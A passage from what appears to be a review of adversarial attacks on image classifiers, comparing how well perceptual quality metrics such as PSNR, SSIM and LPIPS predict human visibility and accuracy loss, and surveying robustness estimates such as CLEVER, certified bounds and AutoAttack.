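These ratios exaggerate the problem for ordinary attacks. Two of the ten perturbations changed a single red value in the picture, and in about half of those trials the participants gave up without noticing anything. Changing one value has almost no effect on the average SSIM, so 1 − SSIM is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large. The 2019 version compared the measures by the spread of the distances at which people noticed a change, which depends less on such tiny values. L3 was the best by that criterion, though Sen and colleagues still found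 significant variability.

### Why the studies disagree

Fezza and colleagues varied the amount of noise widely and asked people how bad it looked. Sen and colleagues varied the pattern of the noise while keeping it just noticeable. PSNR can do well in the first kind of test and badly in the second. If people notice some patterns at 42 dB and others only at 30 dB, PSNR will still rank most images correctly when they range from 10 to 60 dB, but a PSNR of 36 dB will not show whether a person would notice a particular perturbation.

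The tasks also differ in difficulty. Sen and colleagues' participants could switch between the original and the changed version in the same place on the screen, which makes small differences easier to spot than viewing them side by side. Sharif and colleagues asked participants only to label the image, so a change had to be much stronger to affect their answers.

Comparing different sets of photographs adds another difficulty. Clements and Lao, in *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images*, asked 86 people to rate images from PGD and three modified versions of it, with 1 as the best score and 5 as the worst:

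| Attack | CIFAR-10: PSNR | CIFAR-10: opinion | ImageNet: PSNR | ImageNet: opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 32.3 dB | 3.87 | 22.9 dB | 2.24 |
| Pixel clustering | 35.6 dB | 2.99 | 24.3 dB | 1.94 |
| Variance filtering | 37.2 dB | 2.90 | 25.3 dB | 1.58 |
| SSIM-guided | 36.3 dB | 2.92 | 23.2 dB | 1.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the four attacks ranked in the same order by PSNR as by viewers' opinion scores, and on ImageNet the two rankings differed on only one pair. However, every ImageNet result had a lower PSNR and a better opinion score than every CIFAR-10 result.

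Part of this reversal may be an error. Clements and Lao give a budget of 0.03 for their sample ImageNet images, and a perturbation within that budget cannot produce a PSNR below 30.5 dB. If the pixel scale was wrong, the order of the attacks on ImageNet would still be correct, but the comparison with CIFAR-10 would be meaningless.

### Noticing without the original

People who see an adversarial image in practice seldom have the original to compare it with. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people one bird photograph at a time and asked whether it was perturbed. They almost always missed perturbations with a budget of 1/255, but detected most at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

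The participants saw examples of perturbed and unperturbed images beforehand, and each participant's 50 images were five versions each of ten photographs. A guard or moderator who sees each picture once would probably notice less.

A test on photographs of faces gave lower figures. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that volunteers picked out the perturbed image 35% of the time at a budget of 4/255, which it describes as chance level, and 61% at 8/255. The lowest possible PSNR at 8/255 is the same in both studies, so this limit alone could not have predicted whether volunteers would be right about 60% or more than 80% of the time.

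Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, studied six attacks with no limit on the pixel change. Three recolour a photograph, and three redraw it with an image generator. In the study, 346 participants rated single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). None of the attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. Images from the recolouring attack cAdv, for example, averaged −1.67, compared with 0.92 for the real photographs in the same experiment.

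### Why visibility need not predict errors

Redgrave and Czajka's bird photographs show how visibility and classifier error can come apart. They tested networks on the same dataset with AutoAttack. The last two columns give the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet121 and of one that had undergone "friendly" adversarial training, which uses the mildest perturbations that still cause errors:

| Budget | Lowest possible PSNR | Human detection | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
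| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 76.9% | 60.7% |
| 1/255 | 48.1 dB | Almost never | 0.05% | 51.4% |
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB | Poor | 0.00% | 42.5% |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | More than half | 0.01% | 26.7% |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | More than 80% | 0.00% | 7.8% |

As the perturbation increased from 1/255 to 8/255, it went from almost invisible to fairly obvious. The ordinary network's accuracy was practically zero throughout, so even a metric that tracked visibility perfectly would not track that network's accuracy, although it would track the adversarially trained network's accuracy well.

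Visibility and classification error also depend on different properties of the perturbation. Reversing a perturbation's sign changes its effect on the classifier but hardly changes how noisy the image looks. A small change in the right place can also affect the network while it is still too weak for people to notice. In the cat photograph with the altered 8 × 12 rectangle, Inception v3's label changed to "lynx" at a strength of 20, but people didn't notice the alteration until the strength reached 35.

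Fazlija and colleagues started with adversarial images that all fooled one network and counted how many of four other networks each image also fooled. For each of the six attacks, the Spearman correlation between this count and human ratings of naturalness was between −0.16 and 0.08, so images that looked more natural were hardly better or worse at fooling other networks.

Those correlations are probably too close to zero. For one of the recolouring attacks, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 images, fewer than two per image, and averages of so few ratings are noisy, which weakens any correlation. For another, 92% of the images fooled none of the four networks, so the number of networks fooled varied little. Results for the attack ACA varied more, with 17% of its images fooling none of the networks and 53% fooling all four, but its correlation was still only −0.07.

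## Can an attack be built to score well and still succeed?

Yes, an attacker can include a quality metric in the attack, and researchers have done this with SSIM and with metrics based on neural networks. The resulting images fool the classifier and score well because the attack optimizes for both.

### How a quality score enters an attack

Let D be any measure of how far the changed image x′ is from the original x, such as L2 or 1 − SSIM, and let J be the classifier's loss. D can enter the attack in two ways:

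- As a limit: make J(x′) as large as possible while D(x, x′) stays at or below a fixed maximum.
- As a penalty: make J(x′) − λ · D(x, x′) as large as possible, where λ sets how much loss the attacker will give up for a better score.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* that researchers turned to penalties because the strict problem of finding the closest image that gets the wrong label is hard to solve directly.

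If an attack must keep SSIM at or above 0.95, every successful image will score at least 0.95, however robust the classifier is. If the attack uses a penalty instead, the scores depend on the penalty weight λ. A good score for a successful attack may therefore reflect only the attacker's objective, and it reveals little about the classifier. The success rate under a stated limit is much more informative.

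An attacker can also hold a score constant. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, describe a method that raises one quality metric while the mean squared error stays fixed. Let g₁ be the gradient of the quantity to raise and g₂ the gradient of the score to hold. Each step follows

g₁ − [(g₁ · g₂) / (g₂ · g₂)] g₂

which is g₁ without the part that would change the held score. The same step works if g₁ is the gradient of a classifier's loss. If the two gradients are 60 degrees apart, the loss still rises at 87% of its full rate. An image has thousands of pixel values, so ruling out one direction usually costs the attacker little.

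ERGAS is easy to exploit in this way. Take a linear classifier whose weights have the same L2 norm in the red, green and blue bands, and an image with band means of 150, 100 and 20. The most efficient perturbation for a given PSNR is proportional to the weights. For a given ERGAS, it is proportional to the weights times the square of each band's mean, which moves nearly all the change out of the dark blue band:

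| Perturbation | Typical change in red, green, blue | PSNR | ERGAS | Shift in the classifier's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for PSNR | 8, 8, 8 | 30.1 dB | 23.8 | The same |
| Best for ERGAS | 16.4, 7.3, 0.3 | 27.8 dB | 7.6 | The same |

ERGAS improves by two thirds and PSNR gets 2.3 dB worse, but the effect on the classifier is identical.

### An early attack guided by SSIM

*Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, by Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, presents PQP, a black-box attack that uses SSIM to both limit and guide the perturbation. PQP can't compute the classifier's gradient, but it can compute the gradient of SSIM, which shows how sensitive SSIM is to each pixel.

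In each round, PQP picks 20 random pixels from the two thirds of the image where SSIM is least sensitive and changes each by one level. It submits this image and a version with the opposite changes to the classifier, and keeps whichever works better. If 20 attempts in a row fail to help, it accepts a change anyway to avoid getting stuck. The least sensitive pixels are mostly on edges and textures, which classifiers also rely on heavily, so restricting changes to them does not weaken the attack much and can even help it.

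On CIFAR-10, PQP had to make a network assign at least 90% confidence to the class it had originally scored lowest. The attack counted as a failure if SSIM fell below 0.95. It succeeded on 98.6% of images, with an average SSIM of 0.989 and a PSNR of 39.8 dB. An iterative white-box attack succeeded at about the same rate, 98.7%.

A test on face recognition shows more clearly what the guidance does. The system turned each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, and an attack succeeded if it moved this list close enough to the average for another person. Gragnaniello and colleagues varied the share of pixels from which PQP could choose:

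| Pixels available to the attack | Success rate | SSIM | PSNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 72.0% | 0.968 | 39.4 dB |
| The 66% where SSIM is least sensitive | 94.2% | 0.976 | 38.6 dB |
| The 33% where SSIM is least sensitive | 98.0% | 0.981 | 37.7 dB |

As the guidance got stricter, the success rate and SSIM both rose while PSNR fell, so the stronger perturbations did less harm to the images by SSIM but more by PSNR. The averages include only images that were attacked successfully, so the first row leaves out the 28% of cases that were hardest to attack. This would not explain why the two metrics move in opposite directions.

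The metrics also gave conflicting rankings when Gragnaniello and colleagues compared their attack, PQP, with others on the face system. PQP had the best SSIM (0.978), but its PSNR was 3.3 dB worse than that of the iterative white-box attack. Another black-box attack, NAttack, scored better than PQP on VIF, which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, but worse on SSIM. Gragnaniello and colleagues attribute some of these contradictions to averaging only over images where the attack succeeded, and recommend looking at the images. They consider SSIM and PSNR the most reliable metrics for such small images, although the two gave conflicting results for PQP.

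An attack's success can also depend on which quality limit it must meet. One competing method, which estimates the gradient for groups of pixels, succeeded on 16% of the face images when SSIM had to be at least 0.95, but on 99.98% when the only requirement was a PSNR above 30 dB.

### Comparing images by neural-network features

LPIPS and DISTS compare what a neural network computes from two images instead of comparing their pixels. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate LPIPS as follows:

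1. Run each image through an image classifier, such as AlexNet, and record the activations (the outputs of its internal units) at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the results into one long vector, φ(x).

LPIPS is then the straight-line distance between the two vectors, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂. The original 2018 version also weights each feature to match human judgements of similarity.

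According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023), DISTS smooths the features and compares overall measures of them instead of the differences at each position. This makes it less sensitive to distortions such as small shifts.

Metrics that compare network features, such as LPIPS, can be expected to follow classification errors more closely than PSNR does. A typical classifier computes its class scores as a linear function of its last-layer features, h. If w_a and w_b are the weights for classes a and b, a change Δh in the features can reduce the score lead of a over b by at most ‖w_a − w_b‖ · ‖Δh‖. The label therefore can't change unless the features do. However, the features can change a lot without changing the label, and the bound applies only to the features of the classifier under attack, while LPIPS usually takes its features from another network.

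*Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?* (Bezirganyan, 2023) shows how much the choice of network matters. Bezirganyan attacked VGG-16 with PGD, then added the same perturbations to different photographs. The perturbations fooled the network 99% of the time on the photographs they were made for and 7% of the time on the others. The two groups have nearly the same PSNR because they differ only where clipping removed part of a change.

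LPIPS distinguished harmful from harmless perturbations only when it used the same network as the classifier, VGG-16. With VGG-16 features, it gave the harmful images clearly larger distances. The gap between the two sets of scores, measured by how far one distribution would have to move to match the other, was 0.181. With AlexNet features, it was 0.005.

Bezirganyan concludes that LPIPS is unsuitable for comparing attacks because the attack also distorts its scores. This objection is fair if LPIPS is meant to measure what people see, but the same sensitivity is useful for predicting classification errors.

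The results were different for Wasserstein attacks, which limit how far brightness moves across the picture instead of how much each pixel changes. The gap was between 0.157 and 0.513 with AlexNet features, even though the attack had targeted VGG-16. Bezirganyan takes this as a sign that these attacks transfer to other networks. But such a perturbation follows the contours of the photograph it was made for and may look out of place on another, so part of the gap may be unrelated to fooling the network.

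### Attacks with an LPIPS limit

Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS as the limit for two white-box attacks. The first, PPGD, adapts PGD: it takes a step that raises the loss, and pulls the image back if LPIPS exceeds the limit ε. The second, LPA, uses a penalty:

loss − λ · max(0, LPIPS − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. LPA adjusts λ until it finds an image within the limit.

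They tested ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, based on AlexNet features. "Perceptual adversarial training" means training on images from a faster version of LPA:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack, 8/255 | PPGD | LPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual adversarial | 71.6% | 28.7% | 26.6% | 9.8% |

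With the same LPIPS limit, the perceptually trained network kept 26.6% accuracy under PPGD and 9.8% under LPA, so accuracy also depends on how well the attack searches. The network trained against L∞ attacks classified about half the images correctly under the attack used in its training but almost none under PPGD or LPA, because an LPIPS limit allows changes that an L∞ limit of 8/255 rules out.

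The work also gives a good reason to use LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues ran attacks that add noise, shift parts of the picture or change its colours. L-norm distances differed greatly across these attacks, while LPIPS distances were similar for attacks that people found about equally visible. Average LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a change. This helps explain why perceptual training protected against kinds of attack it had not included. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the best perceptually trained network withstood all of five such attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained on a single kind of attack.

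Ghildyal and Liu replied that this work left open whether LPIPS itself withstands small perturbations. They showed, as Kettunen and colleagues had in 2019, that it does not. But their attack worsens an image's LPIPS score without visibly changing the image. An attacker trying to evade an LPIPS limit needs the opposite, a visible change that keeps a good score. Laidlaw and colleagues collected human ratings that covered images from PPGD and LPA, and their high correlation with LPIPS suggests that these two attacks did not exploit LPIPS much in that way.

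### A diffusion attack scored on seven metrics

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by image quality and classification accuracy. The paper's attack uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The attack partly turns a photograph back into noise and lets the model rebuild it. After each step, it adjusts the model's internal code for the picture so that the classifier gives a wrong class a higher probability. It finds these adjustments by submitting trial images to the classifier and using the probabilities returned.

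Chen and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the adjustments, including SimBA, which alters one number in the code at a time, and ZOsignSGD, which alters all of them at once. They also tested two kinds of guidance, one that steers the rebuilding towards the classifier's second choice and another that searches for a small change to the model's text prompt that helps the attack.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 classifiers. DiffAttack, ACA and APA-GC are earlier diffusion attacks that work on a substitute classifier. The accuracies are averages over the classifiers:

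| Attack | Accuracy | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 24.5 dB | 0.721 | 0.077 | 0.085 |
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 23.3 dB | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.118 |
| ZOsignSGD, twice the queries | 12.1% | 23.3 dB | 0.685 | 0.107 | 0.117 |
| ZOsignSGD, steered to the second choice | 11.7% | 21.6 dB | 0.639 | 0.164 | 0.167 |
| ZOsignSGD, with prompt search | 15.4% | 23.2 dB | 0.683 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
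| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 22.5 dB | 0.664 | 0.143 | 0.155 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 18.0 dB | 0.565 | 0.386 | 0.259 |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 21.1 dB | 0.667 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

SimBA had the best score on all seven full-reference metrics (PSNR, SSIM, ERGAS, SAM, MS-SSIM, FSIM and TOPIQ-FR), but it was by far the weakest attack. This fits the idea that milder changes do less harm, but most of the other results do not. ZOsignSGD scored better than DiffAttack on every metric, yet left about half as much classification accuracy. ACA and DiffAttack left almost the same accuracy, although their PSNR values differ by 4.5 dB.

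Across the six unguided attacks and four earlier ones (the three in the table and a variant of APA-GC), accuracy correlates only weakly with PSNR (Spearman correlation 0.13) and LPIPS (−0.10). Ten attacks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. LPIPS and DISTS are also no better than PSNR at separating DiffAttack from ACA.

Steering towards the second choice lowered accuracy from 21.3% to 11.7%. It also lowered PSNR by 1.7 dB and SSIM by 0.045, and raised LPIPS and DISTS by about 0.05 each. Chen and colleagues explain that strong steering can add features of the competing class to the picture. Doubling the number of queries instead lowered accuracy to 12.1% with no loss of quality. Two attacks can therefore reduce accuracy about equally but have different quality scores, because one uses more queries and the other makes larger changes to the picture.

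All the PSNR values are also well below 30.1 dB, the lowest value an attack with a budget of 8/255 can produce. Even SimBA, which left most of the accuracy intact, reached only 24.5 dB. Much of the pixel error probably comes from the diffusion model, which changes many fine details when it rebuilds a photograph.

Full-reference scores are not meaningful when an attack generates a new picture instead of changing an existing one. Chen and colleagues included one such method, NatADiff, which creates an image from the name of the class. Its PSNR was 9.1 dB because the score was computed between two different pictures, yet it left the classifier with 34.3% accuracy, more than ZOsignSGD did. Zhang and colleagues generate new pictures of a particular corgi in other poses and places. They replace the distance from one photograph with a generative model of the dog, so there is no single original from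 which to compute PSNR or SSIM.

### Attacking the metric

Ghildyal and Liu tested the metrics on 12,227 sets of images, each with an original and two distorted versions. They used only sets in which all the human raters agreed which version was closer to the original. They then perturbed the closer version until the metric ranked the other one closer. Common attacks such as FGSM and PGD could reverse the rankings of every metric they tested. In one example, PGD reversed the LPIPS ranking with a typical pixel change of 2.1 levels, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 41.7 dB relative to the unperturbed version.

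An attack can reverse an L2 ranking too, but only if the two versions were already nearly tied. If their typical pixel errors are 20 and 22 levels, the attacker must add a perturbation of at least 2 levels, because L2 can't grow by more than the size of the perturbation. The same limit applies to PSNR, which is calculated from the same pixel errors. LPIPS has no comparably tight limit, because a network can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in its features. *R-LPIPS* (2023) notes that metrics built on deep features inherit the networks' sensitivity to adversarial perturbations.

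According to Antsiferova and colleagues, Ghildyal and Liu's results show that the more accurate learned metrics are less robust than traditional ones. Antsiferova and colleagues themselves attacked 15 metrics that rate an image without comparing it to an original, and measured the damage to the images with PSNR, SSIM and mean squared error. They chose these three because they are full-reference metrics with fixed formulas. An attacker cannot change any pixel in an identical copy of an image without lowering its PSNR.

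SSIM is easier to manipulate than PSNR. Wang and colleagues changed SSIM greatly without changing the mean squared error, which determines PSNR, and PQP raised SSIM by selecting which pixels to change.

But a metric can be hard to fool and still predict accuracy poorly. An attacker seldom needs to fool PSNR, because a change that PSNR correctly measures as tiny is often enough to cause a misclassification.

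### Metrics trained to resist attacks

Researchers have tried to make learned metrics more robust through adversarial training. R-LPIPS applied it to LPIPS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) got much better results with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a vector, and the angle between two vectors serves as a measure of how similar the images are.

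They tested the metrics on two collections of human judgements about which of two images is closer to a reference. NIGHTS contains generated images that differ in such things as pose and colour, and BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various distortions. The attack changed the reference image by at most 4/255 per pixel value. The figures are the shares of cases in which the metric agreed with people:

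| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

DreamSim combines three networks and learned from human judgements, and LipSim is a more robust network trained to imitate it. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but here it improved agreement with people on both collections. Croce and colleagues suggest that this training makes the network rely more on features that carry meaning. On BAPPS, however, robust CLIP was still right less than half the time under attack, which is worse than guessing.

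They also used the metrics to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. Ordinary CLIP recognised 91.6% of these images, but only 4.2% after an attack designed to make them resemble harmless ones, with a budget of 8/255. A robust version of CLIP recognised 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after.

These metrics are better suited to measuring what people see, but they may be worse at predicting an ordinary classifier's errors. The robust version in the detection test was trained to keep a perturbed image's vector close to the clean image's vector. Perturbations of 1/255 can reduce some ordinary networks to almost zero accuracy, and a metric trained this way would probably rate such images as nearly unchanged. LPIPS with VGG-16 features could separate perturbations that harmed VGG-16 from harmless ones because it shared that network's weakness.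 Croce and colleagues did not test whether their metrics predict classification errors.

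## What does predict how much accuracy will fall?

The best predictor is the distance from each image to the classifier's nearest decision boundary, where the top class ties with another. An attack can change the label only if its perturbation budget is at least as large as that distance. Computing the exact distance is impractical for large networks, but someone with access to the classifier can estimate it from the original image alone.

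A prediction of how much accuracy will fall is most useful before an attack, or when attacking every image would take too long. Quality scores require the perturbed image, and anyone who has that image and the classifier can run the classifier on it instead.

### Margin divided by gradient

Suppose the classifier gives image x the label c, and let g(x) be its score for c minus its score for some other class. If the other class is the runner-up, g is the margin. A small perturbation δ changes g by about ∇g · δ, where ∇g is the gradient of g, and the label changes once g falls below zero. By a standard result called Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ₚ can lower this estimate of g by at most ‖∇g‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The smallest perturbation that changes the label therefore has a size of about

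distance ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q

For a linear classifier this is exact, apart from the limits of the pixel range. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) derives the formula for any norm, and *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives the "dual" norm that belongs to each type of budget:

| Budget | Most efficient perturbation | Divide the margin by |
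| --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ | Change every pixel value by the same amount | L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of its entries' sizes) |
| L2 | Change each value in proportion to its gradient entry | L2 norm of the gradient |
| L1 | Change only the value with the largest gradient entry | L∞ norm of the gradient (its largest entry) |

L0 has no dual norm, but we can get a similar estimate by ranking the pixels by how much g would fall if each were changed as far as possible, then counting how many it takes to bring g to zero.

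The runner-up class does not always have the nearest boundary. If a classifier scores a picture of a dog 3 points higher for "dog" than for "cat", and an attack can reduce that lead by 0.3 points per unit of perturbation budget, the cat boundary is 10 units away. If the lead over "wolf" is 4 points but the attack can reduce it by 0.8 points per unit, the wolf boundary is only 5 units away. The estimate should therefore be the smallest distance over all the other classes.

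Here are three invented images, each with an FGSM-style perturbation that moves every pixel value by 8 steps in the most harmful direction:

| Image | Margin | L1 norm of the gradient, per step | Estimated distance | Margin after the perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 12 steps | 2 |
| B | 6 | 1.5 | 4 steps | −6 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 10 steps | 0.4 |

The PSNR is 30.1 dB in all three cases, but only B changes class. A and B start with the same margin, so the margin alone would not have predicted this difference. C starts with a third of B's margin but keeps its label because its margin shrinks more slowly.

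### From distances to an accuracy curve

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define accuracy under the strongest possible attack as the share of test images whose distance is greater than the budget. Images that the classifier already gets wrong have a distance of zero. Suppose ten images have L∞ distances of 0, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20 steps:

| Budget | Lowest possible PSNR | Accuracy under attack |
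| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 90% |
| 2 steps | 42.1 dB | 80% |
| 4 steps | 36.1 dB | 60% |
| 8 steps | 30.1 dB | 30% |
| 16 steps | 24.0 dB | 10% |

The second column would be the same for any classifier, while the third comes entirely from the distances.

PSNR can supply those distances when an attack finds the smallest L2 change that fools the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a PSNR of 46.9 dB means an L2 distance of 0.25, and 34.9 dB means a distance of 1. A high average PSNR then indicates a fragile classifier, because small changes were enough to fool it. But these PSNR values come from running the attack, so they measure robustness instead of predicting it.

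Comparing two classifiers at a single perturbation budget can be misleading. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks. At an L2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack left one network with 71.1% accuracy and another with 58.9%, but at larger budgets the second was more accurate. Across the range of L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking.

The type of budget matters even more. These are AutoAttack accuracies for two of the CIFAR-10 networks:

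| Trained against | L∞ budget of 8/255 | L2 budget of 0.5 | L1 budget of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ attacks | 67.8% | 70.9% | 10.3% |
| L1 attacks | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |

A perturbation that uses the whole L1 budget of 12 can have a PSNR anywhere from 24 dB, if it changes a few values a lot, to 48 dB, if it changes all of them slightly. PSNR therefore would not show which kind of attack a network had faced.

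### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes the margin keeps falling at the rate given by the gradient at the original image. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested this assumption on a 12-layer network that separates ships from planes. They searched for the closest boundary point to each image and compared its distance with the first-order estimate. For images very near the boundary, the estimate was about half the true distance. For images further away, it was too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more.

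The direction of the gradient was more useful than its size. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed that direction until the label changed, they travelled on average 1.06 times the shortest distance needed to change it. The method failed on 7% of the images because the path left the valid range of pixel values before the label changed. The network was small, used an unusual activation function and took 200 summary values per image instead of pixels, so these results may not apply to larger networks.

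Attacks such as DeepFool deal with curvature by recalculating the gradient at every step. The FAB attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), does the same but also biases each step towards the original image, which helps it find smaller changes.

A defence can also make the gradient uninformative, which researchers call gradient masking. If a classifier first rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, its output doesn't change until a pixel moves to another level, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the estimated distance is infinite. But a change that pushes pixels to another level may still fool the classifier. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for ways to measure it, because the usual remedy, designing a stronger attack for each suspect network, takes a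 lot of time.

### CLEVER and the dispute over it

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to account for curvature with a score called CLEVER. It replaces the gradient at the image with L, the largest gradient norm within a chosen radius. The margin g cannot fall faster than L, so if L were known exactly, no perturbation within the radius and smaller than g/L could change the label.

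To estimate L, CLEVER computes gradients at 1,024 random points near the image, keeps the largest norm, and repeats this 500 times. It then fits the 500 maxima with a distribution that has an upper limit and uses that limit as L. This requires about 512,000 gradients per image and target class, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack in the same study ran for 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

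The scores were mostly below the distances that attacks found, as they should be. But on the ImageNet network Inception v3, CLEVER exceeded the size of a successful Carlini-Wagner perturbation on up to 25% of images, which a true lower bound could never do. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. The scores also ranked networks unreliably. For attacks with random target classes, these were the average L2 values:

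| Network | CLEVER | Carlini-Wagner attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 |

The two columns rank the networks in opposite orders, although the attack distances are close together.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not guarantee one. If the classifier rounds its input, almost every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER gives a fragile network an extremely high robustness score. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can have a similar effect, with no warning to the user.

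Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that a tester who knows about the rounding can skip it when computing gradients. With this correction, coarse rounding lowered the average score of an ImageNet network from 0.356 to 0.262 instead of inflating it. This answers the rounding example but not the objection about silent failures, since the tester has to know what to correct. The paper also added curvature to the bound, with mixed results. The average score rose from 0.024 to 0.026 when the target was the runner-up class, but fell from 0.049 to 0.036 for random targets.

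*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adapts CLEVER to estimate how much computation an attack will need to hide a person from a detector, but does not present the score as a guarantee.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a distance within which a proof rules out any change of label, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that accuracy under attack is only an upper limit, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists. If a proof covers 40% of the test images and the best attack leaves 55% correct, true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

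Exact proofs of robustness take a lot of computation. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) puts their practical limit at about 100,000 activations. Faster methods replace the network with a simpler, conservative approximation, so they can fail to certify images that are robust. Ngnawé and colleagues wrote that these methods were still hard to scale to large networks.

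Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label, without analysing the network's internals. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) credits the method to Cohen and colleagues and describes its guarantees as probabilistic, because they depend on a sample of noisy copies. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, no perturbation with an L2 size below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies.

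With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the safe distance is 0.25 · 2.33 = 0.58, so any perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image with a PSNR above 39.6 dB is harmless. PSNR alone is enough to show this, but only because someone has already calculated the threshold for this classifier and this image. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original network's answer.

### Standard attack suites

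Since proofs remain limited, most evaluations rely on strong attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks in AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one untargeted and one targeted. The third is a targeted version of FAB. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients, so it can succeed where a defence has masked the gradient.

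AutoAttack was still the standard in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool RobustBench uses. Bunzel found 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench for the L∞ budget of 8/255 alone, published between 2018 and 2024.

The choice of attack affects how much accuracy falls. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet networks with both PGD and AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. In eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The choice of attack also changed how some networks ranked. One network was more accurate than another under PGD (48.4% vs. 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% vs. 43.1%).

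AutoAttack doesn't always find the worst case either. Scionis and colleagues combined several smallest-change attacks and compared the combination with AutoAttack on 13 networks not used to choose it. At the standard L2 budgets, their combination lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average, but at the L∞ budgets, AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more. They warn that the results may not be reliable for defences that mask gradients, because their attacks all use gradients.

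### Predicting robustness without a full attack

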